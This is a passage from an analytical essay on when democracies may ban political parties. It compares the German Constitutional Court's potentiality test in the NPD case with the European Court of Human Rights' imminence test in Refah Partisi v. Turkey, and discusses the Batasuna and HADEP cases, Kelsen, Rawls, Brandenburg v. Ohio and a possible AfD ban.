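The most serious difficulty with the ruling is that the court listed the relevant factors without indicating how much weight each should have. It set no minimum vote share, membership or number of seats. In *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime*, the Dutch legal scholars Gelijn Molier and Bastiaan Rijpkema ask how many seats in parliament would be enough for a ban. They also ask how a court should treat a party with many seats that every other party excludes from government, or one with hardly any seats but a large influence through public agitation.

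The NPD case does not help answer these questions, because nearly all the evidence suggested that the party had little popular support. The party was small, poor, isolated and unsuccessful at elections, so the judges would have reached the same result whatever weight they gave each factor. The weights matter only when the factors conflict, as they would for a party with a fifth of the votes and no allies.

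The ruling also leaves unclear where a party has to succeed. Höhner and Jürgensen note that the judges examined municipalities as well as the federal and state levels, and that they did not rule out a ban on a party that dominates only one region. The forecast period is just as vague, because the court spoke of the present and the foreseeable future, which could mean the next election or the next twenty years. The length of the period matters because a party that has no chance within four years may have a reasonable one within twenty.

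Meier considers the ruling a missed opportunity for a more liberal interpretation of the ban clause, and the unclear threshold is one of his main complaints. The German jurist Thorsten Kingreen, whom Molier and Rijpkema cite, asks what danger the court can mean if not a concrete one. He suspects that specific and weighty indications of success amount to a concrete danger. The judges plainly intended a lower threshold, since they refused to wait until success was probable, but without any weights or numbers it is hard to say how much lower.

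Molier and Rijpkema reply that the uncertainty may be excusable because potentiality protects parties better than the old rule did. This is a good reply as far as the parties are concerned. Potentiality is an additional condition, so any party the court could ban under the new rule could also have been banned under the old one. The vagueness affects only parties that already work systematically against the free democratic basic order, and at worst it leaves them as exposed to a ban as they were before 2017.

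The comparison with 1956 sets a low bar, though, because the old rule allowed bans on parties that posed no threat. A rule can be better than that and still leave too much to the judges' impressions. The reply also does not help the institutions that may apply for a ban, which have to predict how the court will weigh the evidence years later. The Bundesrat waited more than three years to learn that the NPD was too weak to ban. If it had to decide today whether to apply for a ban on a stronger party, it would know from the ruling which facts to collect but not how many would be enough.

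## The view that the danger must be imminent: Refah Partisi v. Turkey

Refah had the popular support that the NPD lacked. It had won a national election and led a government, so it clearly had some chance of success. The Strasbourg judges had to decide whether Turkey had acted at an acceptable time, and they required plausible evidence that the risk to democracy was "sufficiently imminent". They accepted evidence about an election that might have been four years away, even though this requirement sounds far stricter than asking whether success is possible.

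### From election victory to dissolution

Refah was the party of Necmettin Erbakan, an engineer who had led a series of Islamist parties since 1970. According to the European Court of Human Rights, it won about 10 per cent of the vote in the local elections of March 1989 and 16.88 per cent in the general election of 1991. In the general election of 24 December 1995 it came first, with 158 seats and a little over 21 per cent of the vote, which the Court rounded up to 22.

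The judges counted those 158 seats out of 450, which would have given Refah more than a third of parliament. But parliament had just grown from 450 to 550 seats, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Elections Held in 1995*, so the party's share was 29 per cent. A majority required 276 seats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Turkish Premier Quits After Convoluted Election* (1995). Refah was therefore 118 seats short of governing alone, compared with 68 in a parliament of 450. The judges overstated the party's strength, although they relied more on its growth than on the seats it already had.

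The four leading secular parties at first vowed not to govern with Refah, and two of them, the Motherland Party and the True Path Party, formed a government in March 1996. That coalition collapsed on 6 June, after local elections in which Refah had taken 33.5 per cent, according to MEED's *Turkey fresh elections loom as coalition crashes*. On 28 June the True Path Party entered a coalition with Refah, and Erbakan became prime minister. The promise to exclude Refah had lasted about six months, which suggests that such promises are weak evidence that a hostile party will stay out of government.

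Erbakan's government lasted about a year. The army, which saw itself as the guardian of Turkey's secular order, put heavy pressure on it from February 1997. On 21 May the country's chief prosecutor asked the Turkish Constitutional Court to dissolve Refah as a "centre" of activities against secularism. According to the chronology in The Irish Times' *Ankara's power puzzle*, Erbakan stepped down on 18 June and asked the president to hand power to his coalition partner, Tansu Çiller. The president instead chose the Motherland Party's leader, Mesut Yılmaz, who took office on 30 June at the head of a coalition united against the Islamists. RFE/RL (1997) reported that the military had forced Erbakan out. Christian Moe, in a critical 2003 commentary on the case, writes slightly more cautiously that Refah left office peacefully when it lost its majority in parliament, apparently because of pressure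 from the generals.

The Turkish Constitutional Court dissolved Refah on 16 January 1998. The party was in government when the prosecutor applied to ban it, but had been in opposition for more than six months by the time of the ruling.

When the Strasbourg judges discussed timing, they mentioned that Refah had shared power but not how it had lost power. The omission matters because an army that could remove a prime minister could probably also have stopped him from introducing religious law. But a court can hardly treat the possibility of a coup as a safeguard of democracy, so the army's power would have been a poor reason to consider Refah harmless.

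### The three parts of the test

The judgment of 13 February 2003 came from the Grand Chamber, the Strasbourg court's panel of 17 judges for its most important cases. They decided unanimously for Turkey. To find out whether a ban meets a "pressing social need", the European Court of Human Rights asks three things:

1. Is there plausible evidence that the risk to democracy is sufficiently imminent?
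2. Can the acts and speeches of leaders and members be attributed to the party as a whole?
3. Do those acts and speeches together give a clear picture of a society that the party wants and that is incompatible with democracy?

The judges also take a country's history into account. For Turkey, they considered the theocratic rule of the Ottoman period and the importance of secularism to the republic that replaced it.

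Under this test, a party may campaign to change the whole constitution as long as it uses legal and democratic means and the change respects basic democratic principles. Refah's written programme met that standard. The case against the party rested on what seven of its leading figures had said and done. In two speeches in 1993, Erbakan had proposed that citizens choose which of several legal systems to live under. The judges thought this would assign people rights according to their religion. Several deputies had called for sharia, Islamic religious law, which the judges held was incompatible with democracy. Some speakers, including Erbakan, had also hinted at force. In 1994 he asked whether the transition to the party's "just order" would be peaceful or bloody.

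Moe argues that the judges relied on stereotypes about Islam and treated the views of a fundamentalist minority as those of Muslims in general. He thinks they might have built a slender case on the threats of violence alone, given Turkey's recent history of political violence. His criticism concerns the third question more than the first, but the two are connected, because if Refah's aims were less extreme than the judges believed, its chances of winning were much less alarming.

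The judges held as a general principle that a state may act before a party seizes power or takes concrete steps to carry out a policy that would destroy democracy, if the danger is already "sufficiently established and imminent". They found this consistent with the state's duties under the Convention, which include protecting people's rights against private groups as well as against officials.

The judges then applied the principle to Refah, whose growing support gave it "the real potential to seize political power" without having to compromise with a coalition partner. Its policies were dangerous in any case, but a real chance of carrying them out made the danger "more tangible and more immediate". The judges therefore did not fault the Turkish courts for failing to act earlier or for not waiting longer.

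This describes a period in which a state may act. It begins when the danger has become real and lasts at least until the party starts to carry out its plans. The judges found that January 1998 fell within this period, but they did not say when the period began. They only had to decide whether Turkey had exceeded its margin of appreciation, so they did not say whether a ban would have been premature in 1991, when Refah had 62 deputies, or in 1989, when it had a tenth of the local vote.

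The Strasbourg court had already ruled against Turkey for banning three other small parties. The authorities had moved against the United Communist Party and the Socialist Party within a fortnight of their formation, and against the Freedom and Democracy Party (ÖZDEP) within four months, before any of them had had time to do much. However, the judges did not regard the parties' programmes as undemocratic, so those rulings do not show whether a state may ban a small party whose aims really are hostile to democracy.

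### One poll and a distant election

The most striking evidence of imminence was an opinion poll from January 1997, which suggested that Refah would win 38 per cent of the vote in an immediate election and might win 67 per cent at the next regular election, about four years later. The judges also cited the local elections of November 1996, in which Refah had won about 35 per cent. They acknowledged that some polls are unreliable, but thought the figures showed that the party's influence and its chances of governing alone had risen considerably.

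This is thin evidence for dissolving the largest party in parliament. Turkey held its regular nationwide local elections in 1989, 1994 and 1999, so the local vote of November 1996 probably covered only some municipalities. The judges did not explain how a poll could forecast an election four years away. The forecast of 67 per cent was more than three times Refah's share of the vote in 1995. The poll was taken while Refah was in government, and by the day of the ban it was a year old and the party had lost office. Refah's successor won only about 15 per cent in 1999, although the ban and the pressure on Islamists make that a poor test of how Refah would have done.

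The figure of 38 per cent is stronger evidence than it looks. In 1995, parties with a combined 14.4 per cent of the vote won no seats, which benefited the parties that entered parliament. Refah won 28.7 per cent of the seats with 21.3 per cent of the vote. At the same ratio, 38 per cent of the vote would have given it about 51 per cent of the seats, just enough to govern alone. The calculation is rough, because the ratio depends on how the remaining votes are divided. But it suggests that, if the poll was right, Refah could have won a majority at an early election, and the judges could have reached the same conclusion without the forecast of 67 per cent.

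An early election was quite possible. The Irish Times reports that Yılmaz said in August 1997 that he favoured elections in late 1998, and in October that they were likely in 2000. When the Turkish Constitutional Court dissolved Refah in January 1998, the party's next chance to win power was therefore anywhere from under a year to almost three years away. Even after winning, it would have had to pass laws and overcome resistance from the army and the courts.

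The Strasbourg judges evidently used "imminent" to describe how realistic the threat was more than how soon it would arrive. They found the danger sufficiently imminent because Refah had a real chance of governing alone, and so of carrying out its programme without anyone else's consent. A theocracy in Turkey was not imminent in the ordinary sense of being about to happen, and Refah's lawyers had argued in Turkey that the ban failed the American test of a "clear and present danger".

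There is a reasonable argument for using the word this way. Much of the danger from a party that relies on votes arises at once, when it wins a majority. It can then change the laws and, in time, replace the officials who might have stopped it. The last safe opportunity to act therefore comes before the election, even if the party would need years afterwards to dismantle democracy. Proceedings also take time, and lasted eight months against Refah in Turkey and almost five years against the KPD in Germany. If a threat is imminent when the opportunity to prevent it is about to disappear, a court may have to act well before the harm is close.

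But that argument supports acting before the next election, not necessarily years before it. Had it waited another year, the Turkish court could have seen whether Refah kept its support after losing office. A ban on the leading party just before an election, however, looks like an attempt to rig the result and gives that party's voters little time to organise behind anyone else. It is hard to say in general which should prevail. The Strasbourg judges avoided the question by leaving the choice of date to Turkey.

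As a result, the imminence test limits which parties a state may ban more than it limits when the state may ban them. Once a party has a real chance of governing alone, the state can choose when to act over a period that may last several years. A government may use that freedom to gather better evidence, or to time the ban so that it hurts a rival most.

### Three judges who saw no threat

The Grand Chamber was unanimous, but the seven-judge Chamber that first heard the case had found for Turkey by only four votes to three, on 31 July 2001. The court's rules then allowed the party to request a new hearing before the Grand Chamber. Two of the four judges in the Chamber's majority sat on the Grand Chamber, but none of the three dissenters did.

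In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2001), the majority of the Chamber called Refah's aims achievable because the party held nearly a third of the seats and because fundamentalist movements had taken power in other countries. The majority did not rely on the poll. What happened in other countries is weak evidence about a particular party in Turkey. The Grand Chamber improved on this reasoning with a fuller account of Refah's election results and prospects, despite the problems with the poll.

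The three dissenters, Fuhrmann, Loucaides and Bratza (2001), agreed in *Case of Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* that secularism was vital to Turkish democracy. They also accepted that Turkey had a legitimate aim, because there was too little evidence for Refah's claim that business interests were behind the ban. But they objected that nothing Refah had done justified dissolving it. They said that it was the fifteenth party the Turkish Constitutional Court had dissolved in recent times, that it claimed more than 4.3 million members, and that its programme expressly recognised secularism. They argued that the whole case rested on isolated remarks and actions over some six years, and that the authorities had never prosecuted the party's three leading figures for any of them.

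The dissenters went through the evidence item by item. Erbakan's speeches about several legal systems dated from 1993, more than four years before the ban and about three years before he took office. Every minister, including those from the other coalition party, had supported the decree that adjusted civil servants' working hours for Ramadan, and governments had issued similar ones since 1981. The justice minister's visit to a mayor in prison, which the Turkish court had counted as support for anti-secular activity, was short and private, and parliament had declined to open an inquiry. The most extreme statements came from members who held no leading position. Refah had expelled three of them, but only after the prosecutor applied for the ban.

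Their main point was that Refah had governed for a year. They found no compelling evidence that it had taken any steps, before or after entering government, to achieve aims incompatible with the Convention. Moe adds that in office Refah had to preside over closer military-industrial cooperation with Israel and cuts to religious education, which would be surprising for a party about to impose a theocracy.

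The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights answered most of this. It reasoned that old speeches can still count because a party's real programme may emerge only from many statements over a long period, while its chances of carrying it out increase. Some of the remarks were also more recent. In November 1996 one deputy had called sharia the solution for the country, and in May 1997 another said he would fight to the end to introduce it. Refah had nominated such speakers for important posts and distributed one of the speeches to local branches as training material. The judges therefore dismissed the late expulsions as an attempt to escape the ban.

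The judges thought it unrealistic to expect Refah, during its year in government, to put such aims into a programme that it had to negotiate with a centre-right partner. This is plausible, but it makes the evidence one-sided. The court would have counted a religious bill against Refah, but it attributed the absence of one to the coalition. A party with hidden aims and a party that had really become moderate might have behaved in the same way.

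Refah could have shown good faith in other ways, by disowning the speeches when its members made them or by refusing to nominate the speakers. Its failure to do so is better evidence of its intentions than its caution in a coalition. The Grand Chamber therefore had the better argument about what Refah, or at least some of its leading members, wanted. The dissenters were more convincing when they argued that a year in power had revealed little of any plan to abolish democracy, and that the remedy was too severe. The Chamber's majority had stressed that only five deputies lost their seats, while 152 stayed in parliament. The dissenters replied that the party itself was the main applicant, and that the ban had destroyed it.

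They also raised a point about fair warning. Under Turkish law, a party could originally stop the proceedings by expelling the offending members within thirty days. The rule that applied this procedure to cases like Refah's also required the members to have criminal convictions, but anti-secular activities had stopped being a crime in 1991. The Turkish Constitutional Court removed this obstacle by striking down the rule a week before it dissolved the party. The Grand Chamber held that Refah's leaders, as experienced politicians with legal advisers, could have foreseen that the constitution would prevail over an ordinary statute. Even if they could, the authorities had lost a useful way of finding out whether the party would control its own members before they resorted to a ban.

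The judges in 2001 disagreed mainly about what evidence a ban required, not about Refah's popularity, which the dissenters described in detail. The majority accepted evidence that the party would soon be able to act on its alleged aims, but the dissenters wanted evidence that it had begun to do so. Under the dissenters' approach, a state could still have banned a party before it destroyed democracy, but it would have needed evidence beyond speeches and election results.

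### Violence instead of votes

The next important case involved parties that had no prospect of governing their country. In 2003 the Spanish Supreme Court dissolved Herri Batasuna and Batasuna, two Basque separatist parties, because of their links to the armed group ETA. According to the summary in legalblog.ie's *Political Parties [ECHR]*, it found that they belonged to "a terrorist strategy of 'tactical separation'". The European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in *Case of Herri Batasuna and Batasuna v. Spain* (2009).

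The European Court of Human Rights repeated the Refah test with small changes. The risk now had to be "sufficiently and reasonably imminent", though what "reasonably" adds is unclear, and the Court no longer listed the attribution of acts and speeches to the party as a separate point. More importantly, the Court applied the test to a different kind of danger. It accepted the Spanish courts' finding that the parties were linked to ETA, and held that those links could objectively be considered a threat to democracy because Spain had suffered terrorist attacks for many years. It did not need to find that either party was large or growing.

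In one respect this fits the word "imminent" better than the Refah judgment does, because ETA was already killing people and no one had to predict an election result. But it also means that "risk to democracy" can refer either to the risk that a party will win power and abolish democracy or to the risk that it will support violence that makes democratic politics dangerous for its opponents. A party's size is central to the first risk but largely irrelevant to the second, since a small organisation can help to sustain a terrorist campaign.

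If links to violence are enough to justify closing a party, much depends on how a court proves them. A government can easily accuse a party of supporting terrorism when it shares some of a terrorist group's political aims. Turkey did so repeatedly with pro-Kurdish parties. In 2003 its Constitutional Court closed the People's Democracy Party (HADEP) as a "centre of illegal activities" in support of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that the European Union and the United States list as terrorist (Daily Sabah, *European court rules ban of pro-Kurdish party in Turkey unjustified*, 2010). HADEP was a fairly small opposition party founded in 1994.

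In *HADEP and Demir v. Turkey* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights found that this ban violated freedom of association. The court did not accept that a party supports terrorism merely because it advocates self-determination for the Kurds, even if the PKK wants the same thing. Otherwise a state could remove a whole subject from democratic debate as soon as an armed group took it up. In 2016 the court also ruled against Turkey over the Democratic Society Party (DTP), another pro-Kurdish party, which the Turkish Constitutional Court had dissolved in December 2009.

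The Batasuna and HADEP cases ended differently because the evidence connecting each party to violence differed. Closeness to power does not explain the results, since neither party was about to govern its country. The cases help in judging parties with alleged links to armed groups, but they help little in deciding when electoral growth becomes dangerous enough to justify a ban. Refah is still the main precedent on that question, and that party was already the largest in parliament. The Strasbourg court has not settled how much smaller a peaceful but hostile party could be before a ban became premature.

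## The view that a democracy should wait for unlawful acts, or never ban

In 1932, the last full year of the Weimar Republic, the Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen considered whether a democracy may use dictatorial means to save itself. He answered that a democracy that holds out against the will of the majority "has stopped being a democracy". He wrote that its supporters must stay loyal to their flag even while the ship is sinking, and hope that the idea of freedom will return stronger.

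Kelsen recognised the danger in this view. He called democracy the form of government that defends itself least, and wrote that it seemed condemned to feed its worst enemy at its own breast. Baume and Ragazzoni's *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy* (2026) shows that he still held this view after 1945, although the Nazis had persecuted him because of his Jewish origins. Some who share his doubts about party bans would never allow one, while others would allow one once the party breaks the law.

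### Majority rule and equal chances

Kelsen believed that nobody can prove a political value absolutely right. He concluded that no person or institution is entitled to impose its values on everyone else, and that a society can do no better than live under rules that as many of its members as possible accept. He therefore defended majority rule, even where the majority is ignorant. He also concluded that every political conviction has an equal claim to compete for support, and that a minority must keep a full opportunity to become the majority because it may turn out to be right.

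Majority rule and equal chances are separate arguments against party bans. The argument from majority rule applies only to a party that most people support, and none of the parties in the German and Turkish cases had majority support when the courts ruled. A state that bans a party with 1 per cent of the vote, or even 21 per cent, is not defying the majority. The case against banning a small party therefore has to rest on equal chances.

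But that argument can also count against Kelsen. If minorities must always be able to become majorities, then a majority that abolishes elections takes away what he wanted to protect. Bastiaan Rijpkema, whose theory Nitzschner summarises, defends party bans on similar grounds. He sees democracy as a process of making decisions that people can later revoke, and he would allow the state to intervene when a party fundamentally threatens that process. The German jurist Gustav Radbruch had shared Kelsen's relativism, but in 1934 he came to think that a democracy should tolerate every opinion except those that claim to be absolute and reject the rules of democracy.

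Kelsen could reply that this shows only that it is wrong to abolish democracy, not that officials should decide in advance who will abolish it. This is a good reply, but it shifts the argument from relativism to the question of whom to trust with that decision.

Kelsen also expected majorities and minorities to moderate each other through compromise. Baume and Ragazzoni object that he never really explained why a majority would restrain itself. A party that can govern alone has little need to compromise, and this worried the Strasbourg judges about Refah.

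Kelsen accepted that a democracy may meet force with force, but he held that it must tolerate the peaceful expression of anti-democratic ideas. He said so in his 1952 farewell lecture at Berkeley, which the political scientist Wolfgang Merkel discusses in *Die Fallstricke der wehrhaften Demokratie* (2024). Kelsen admitted that spreading ideas can be hard to distinguish from preparing a coup, and he offered no method for telling them apart. He thought that a democracy which could not live with this danger was not worth defending.

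### The American line between advocacy and crime

American law does have a method, which comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a criminal case about a leader of the Ku Klux Klan. Brandenburg had invited a television reporter to a rally on a farm in Ohio. The film showed twelve hooded figures, some armed, burning a cross. In a speech, Brandenburg said that if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court continued to suppress the white race, there might have to be "some revengeance taken". He was fined $1,000 and sentenced to one to ten years in prison under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform.

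The judges overturned the conviction. They held that a state may punish people for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the advocacy is directed to inciting or producing "imminent lawless action" and is likely to do so. A prosecutor must therefore prove that the speaker intended lawbreaking and that it was likely to happen soon. Ohio's law did not distinguish teaching that violence is morally necessary from preparing a group to commit it, either for speakers or for people who merely assembled with them.

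The ruling also overturned a 1927 decision that had allowed California to outlaw advocating violent change, on the grounds that such advocacy was dangerous in itself. That reasoning resembled the German aims-only test, although it applied only to people who favoured violence.

One of the judges, William Douglas, explained in a separate opinion why he distrusted forecasts of danger. He wrote that in the cases where the court had applied its older "clear and present danger" test, the threats were "often loud but always puny", and that only judges wedded to the status quo had made them seem serious. In 1951, for instance, the court had upheld the convictions of Communists for agreeing to teach Marxist doctrine, using a formula that weighed the gravity of an evil against its improbability.

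American and Strasbourg judges both use the word "imminent" but mean very different things by it. The American rule sets no number of hours or days but clearly concerns the short time before a crime. It could cover urging an angry crowd to storm a building that evening, but not calling for a revolution some day. In Strasbourg's Refah case, the next election may have been almost three years away.

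The two courts were also concerned with different events, the American court with a crime and the Strasbourg court with an election victory, which is legal. A party that only campaigned could be one day from taking office without meeting the American test, so shortening the period that Strasbourg allows would not turn its test into the American one.

*Brandenburg* concerned the punishment of an individual, so it does not settle whether a state may dissolve a party. The comparison is still fair, because much of the evidence in party-ban cases is speech that would be legal in the United States.

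Meier wants to bring German law closer to this approach. Article 21 refers to a party's aims "or" the behaviour of its adherents, and he would read the "or" as "and", so that a ban would require unlawful conduct as well as hostile aims. He finds the potentiality requirement far too weak, because it spares only parties that are completely powerless. In practice, he would prefer that Germany stop applying for bans. He argues that the two successful applications had little effect, because the NPD followed the SRP and a new Communist party, the DKP, followed the KPD.

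Höpner (2024), in *Verbot der AfD zum Schutz der Demokratie?*, adds that party bans are untypical of established democracies, and that there are good reasons for this. But Hogan counts nineteen European states with such bans, which suggests they are less unusual than Höpner claims.

### Who decides who the enemy is

Few theorists now share Kelsen's relativism, which many people after 1945 blamed for the fall of the Weimar Republic. Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman are among the few who openly side with him against militant democracy, though without mentioning relativism. In *What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?* (2017), they argue that any decision about who counts as an enemy of democracy contains "an irreducible element of arbitrariness".

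Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman argue that a vote is democratic only if the right people can take part in it, and that a vote cannot settle who those people are, because somebody must first decide who may vote on that question. They conclude that no democratic procedure can coherently draw the boundaries of the political community, and that no earlier rule can govern the decision either.

Baume and Ragazzoni reply with a Swiss example. In a February 2020 referendum, a majority voted to extend the country's anti-racism law to discrimination based on sexual orientation, so voters evidently can decide democratically which views are unacceptable in public debate. But unlike a party ban, the extension restricted certain kinds of speech and conduct without excluding anyone from politics. People who opposed it could vote against it and campaign to repeal it.

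A better reply is that the argument would also make every voting age arbitrary in a way that makes it illegitimate, which few people would accept. Every democracy has to decide how old voters must be and whether foreigners may vote, and it cannot settle those questions by a vote without first deciding who takes part. The argument is also wrong that courts have no earlier rule to follow. Since 1949, long before the NPD was founded, the German constitution has named the free democratic basic order as the thing to protect. Judges may apply such a rule badly, as they may any law.

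Some defenders of militant democracy try to limit arbitrary decisions by protecting as little as possible. In Nitzschner's account, Alexander Kirshner would allow intervention only when a group interferes with other people's political participation, and only to restore that participation. Even then, Nitzschner argues, a country that treats its existing institutions as the essence of democracy may suppress people who want a radically different kind of democracy.

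Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman's warning about abuse is a stronger argument. Those who hold the power to ban parties can use it to exclude more and more of their competitors, and so damage democracy as its enemies would. Turkey has banned Kurdish and Islamist parties more than twenty times, according to Kouroutakis (2025), in *Against Militant Democracy*. *Neo-militant Democracy and (Un)fulfilled Destination of Consolidated Democracies?*, which compares the six founding members of the European Union, argues against the two theorists' hypothesis about the effects of such restrictions. But those six countries have long-established democratic institutions, and abuse is most likely where courts are weak.

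### Rawls's exception

The American philosopher John Rawls took a position between Kelsen and the supporters of early bans. In a passage of *A Theory of Justice* that Kouroutakis quotes, he grants that an intolerant group has no right to complain when others do not tolerate it. Defenders of the aims-only test rely on much the same idea. But Rawls would let the state restrict the group's freedom only when the tolerant "sincerely and with reason" believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger.

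Rawls requires both sincerity and good reason. A government that wants to get rid of a rival is not sincere, and one that panics over a tiny sect may be sincere but has no good reason. Hostile aims alone do not justify a ban, so Rawls would probably not have banned the NPD. Unlike Kelsen, he does not require violence, and a party that obeys the law could still endanger free institutions.

This puts Rawls closer to the German and Strasbourg courts than to Kelsen, and his exception is as vague as their tests. He does not say in this passage how likely or how soon the danger must be. In the Refah case, both the judges who upheld the ban and the three dissenters of 2001 could have cited him in support.

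### A party that obeys the law until it governs

On 30 April 1928, about three weeks before that year's election, Joseph Goebbels explained in a newspaper article, quoted by Huber, why the Nazis wanted seats in parliament. He wrote that they would enter it to arm themselves with the weapons of democracy, and that if democracy was stupid enough to give them free rail passes and salaries, that was its own problem.

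Critics think the tolerant view leaves a democracy with no response to a party that follows this plan patiently. The party commits no crime that would justify stopping it while it is weak, and it can change the law once it governs.

One reply is that hostile movements usually break the law before they gain power. The Nazis did so openly in the 1920s, and the Weimar authorities could have done far more against them by punishing their crimes consistently. This is a good reply about the Nazis, but it does not help against a party that obeys the law.

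Prosecution may also do little to reduce a party's support, at least at first. In Greece, the neo-Nazi party Golden Dawn won 6.9 per cent of the vote in June 2012. The police arrested its leaders in September 2013, and parliament suspended its public funding. Kouroutakis reports that it still won 9 per cent at the 2014 European election and came third in the 2015 national elections.

He would rather rely on election rules than on bans or special criminal laws. Extremist parties usually have more opponents than supporters, and some voting systems let those opponents combine. In France, the far-right National Front won 9.65 per cent of the vote and 35 seats in 1986, under proportional representation. In 1988, after France returned to two-round voting, it won 9.66 per cent and one seat. In the second round, voters whose preferred candidate was no longer running could support a remaining opponent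 of the National Front.

The French example is impressive, but the party had only a tenth of the vote and was not about to take over the country. Against a larger party, the same kind of rule can backfire. Kouroutakis concedes that systems with one seat per district can give a party a majority of the seats with a minority of the votes. Turkey's 10 per cent threshold did not keep Refah out of parliament in 1995, and it gave Refah extra seats by shutting out smaller parties. Election rules therefore work best against parties that are still fairly weak, and a state has the least reason to ban those parties.

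Kouroutakis considers combining such rules with party bans but rejects the idea, partly because scholars dispute whether institutional design can stop anti-democratic parties at all. This reason counts just as much against his own proposal.

Merkel gives a different reason for leaving the matter to voters. When established parties lose votes to an extremist one, they have to ask what they did wrong, and a ban would let them blame their rival instead. He still finds Kelsen's position politically insufficient and would allow the state to stop funding parties that want to abolish liberal democracy.

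Sceptics might also argue that normal politics deals with almost all threats to democracy, and that no special law could stop the rest. Baume and Ragazzoni quote a version of this argument from Müller. It overlooks parties whose support rises for a few years and then falls. Such a party may need to win only once, and a well-timed ban, or even a delay, could keep it out of power until its support falls.

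The last safeguard is the constitution. In Germany, no majority may amend it to remove the principles of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. A court can enforce such limits against a government without predicting what an opposition party will do. But a governing party can replace the judges or ignore them. The legal scholars Ginsburg, Huq and Versteeg, whom Kouroutakis cites, describe constitutional safeguards as at best "speed bumps" that slow the abuse of power. In their view, democracy ultimately depends on citizens who are willing to protest and organise.

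If the citizens are not willing to defend democracy, Kelsen would let it fall. He could accept that risk for himself, but people who voted against the winning party and people who were too young to vote would lose their democracy too.

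## Possible or imminent: how far apart the tests are, and the case of the AfD

The German and Strasbourg judges do not accept that risk. Both courts allow a state to ban a party that has broken no law, but only if there is evidence that the party could do real harm. The German court requires that the party's success be possible, while the Strasbourg court requires that the danger be sufficiently imminent. If the Strasbourg threshold is higher, Germany could ban a party in line with its own constitution and still violate the European Convention on Human Rights.

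The Strasbourg court has not ruled on the potentiality test, because Germany has not banned a party since 1956. Lawyers therefore must argue from judgments about Turkey, Spain and other countries. The argument has become more urgent because more German politicians now want to examine whether to ban Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that won a fifth of the vote in 2025.

### How the German judges defend potentiality

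In the NPD ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court argued at some length that its new test complies with the European Convention on Human Rights. It did not need to, because it was not banning the party, and *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* calls the passage "a shot across the bows". The judges were answering German scholars who thought the European Court of Human Rights allows a ban only when a concrete danger has emerged and the party is about to succeed.

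The German judges started from the principle that a state may act preventively, which Strasbourg had accepted in the Refah case along with some discretion over when to act. They then cited the bans of Batasuna and of EAE-ANV, another Basque party, whose dissolution Strasbourg upheld in 2013. In both cases support for terrorism was enough to justify the ban, and Strasbourg did not ask how large the party was or how much it threatened the constitutional order.

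The judges also relied on Germany's history. The European Court of Human Rights takes account of a country's past, and Article 21 of the Basic Law was Germany's response to the rise of the Nazis. They thought that making the state wait until the end of democracy was probable would defeat the purpose of acting early. They concluded that a German court may presume a "pressing social need" for a ban whenever a party meets the conditions of Article 21.

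A less prominent argument comes from cases that governments lost. When the Strasbourg court ruled against two Turkish bans in 2002 and a Bulgarian one in 2005, it added that the parties had no real chance of bringing about political change. This is consistent with a test that protects parties with no chance, but it does not show that a state may ban every party with some chance, because the rulings did not address parties whose prospects were merely poor.

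### Schuldt's objections

In *Mixed Signals of Europeanization*, Schuldt accepts that the potentiality test brought German law closer to Strasbourg's, and he thinks European human rights law saved the NPD from a ban. He still concludes that the German threshold is too low.

He has the better argument about the Basque parties. Strasbourg requires both a party's means and its goals to be democratic. Batasuna failed on its means, because of its links to ETA, so Strasbourg had no reason to ask how close it was to power. Imminence matters when a party pursues hostile aims peacefully. Schuldt found that, up to 2018, Refah was the only party Strasbourg had treated as an imminent risk because of its political strength. This may be partly because such cases are rare. The political scientists Bourne and Bértoa, whom he cites, found that states have seldom banned parties to prevent the wholesale abolition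 of democracy.

The Spanish cases therefore cannot show how strong a peaceful party has to be. But the two courts agree about violent parties, since the German judges also treat violence as a weighty indication that a party may succeed.

Schuldt also doubts that history can be such a strong argument. In a 2005 Romanian case, the Strasbourg court was willing to consider the country's experience of communist dictatorship, but held that this could not by itself justify acting against a communist party. Schuldt adds that such arguments lose force over time. According to *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime*, Thorsten Kingreen objects that the judges used the example of Weimar uncritically. Researchers have more recently questioned whether the Nazis dismantled democracy by legal means, and put more emphasis on the lack of a democratic spirit in the 1930s. If they are right, Weimar shows less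 clearly that law-abiding parties need to be banned early.

The German judges used history to justify acting somewhat earlier than another country might, but not to justify banning parties regardless of their prospects. This limited use of history is closer to what Strasbourg allows.

Schuldt is less convincing when he says he cannot see how a risk could be imminent unless the party's success is imminent. The Grand Chamber applied the word "imminent" to Refah even though the next election may have been almost three years away. The same judgment, which Schuldt cites against potentiality, relied on Refah's "real potential to seize political power". However, Refah had a realistic chance of governing alone, whereas the German formula also covers a party whose success is very unlikely.

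His strongest point is that the sentence in the Refah judgment allowing a state to act without waiting also requires the danger to be "sufficiently established and imminent". A state may therefore choose when to act once the danger is imminent, but it may not decide that imminence is unnecessary. The German judges treated the margin of appreciation as if it covered both decisions.

### Two scholars who see less of a difference

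German lawyers call a danger concrete when it arises from the facts of an individual case and harm is sufficiently likely. Kingreen thinks that potentiality is in effect a concrete-danger test, because it demands weighty indications about a particular party and its conduct. He is half right, because the judges now require facts about the individual case but don't require that harm be sufficiently likely.

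If Kingreen were entirely right, little of the conflict with Strasbourg would remain. But he also criticises the judges for not going further and adopting the words "sufficiently imminent". Doing so would at least have removed the doubt about which threshold German courts apply.

Dacar, in *The Ban of Political Parties*, goes further and treats potentiality and the pressing social need as the same requirement, which he says the German judges took from Strasbourg and renamed. Under either name, a party can be banned only if it could realistically carry out its programme.

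Dacar is right that neither court would now let a state ban a peaceful party without influence. But he matches the two tests too closely. Only the question of imminence corresponds to potentiality, and whether there is a pressing social need also depends on what the party wants and whose words count as the party's. His account of Batasuna is also a problem for the comparison, since he describes the party as incapable of seriously influencing Spanish politics, yet Strasbourg upheld the ban.

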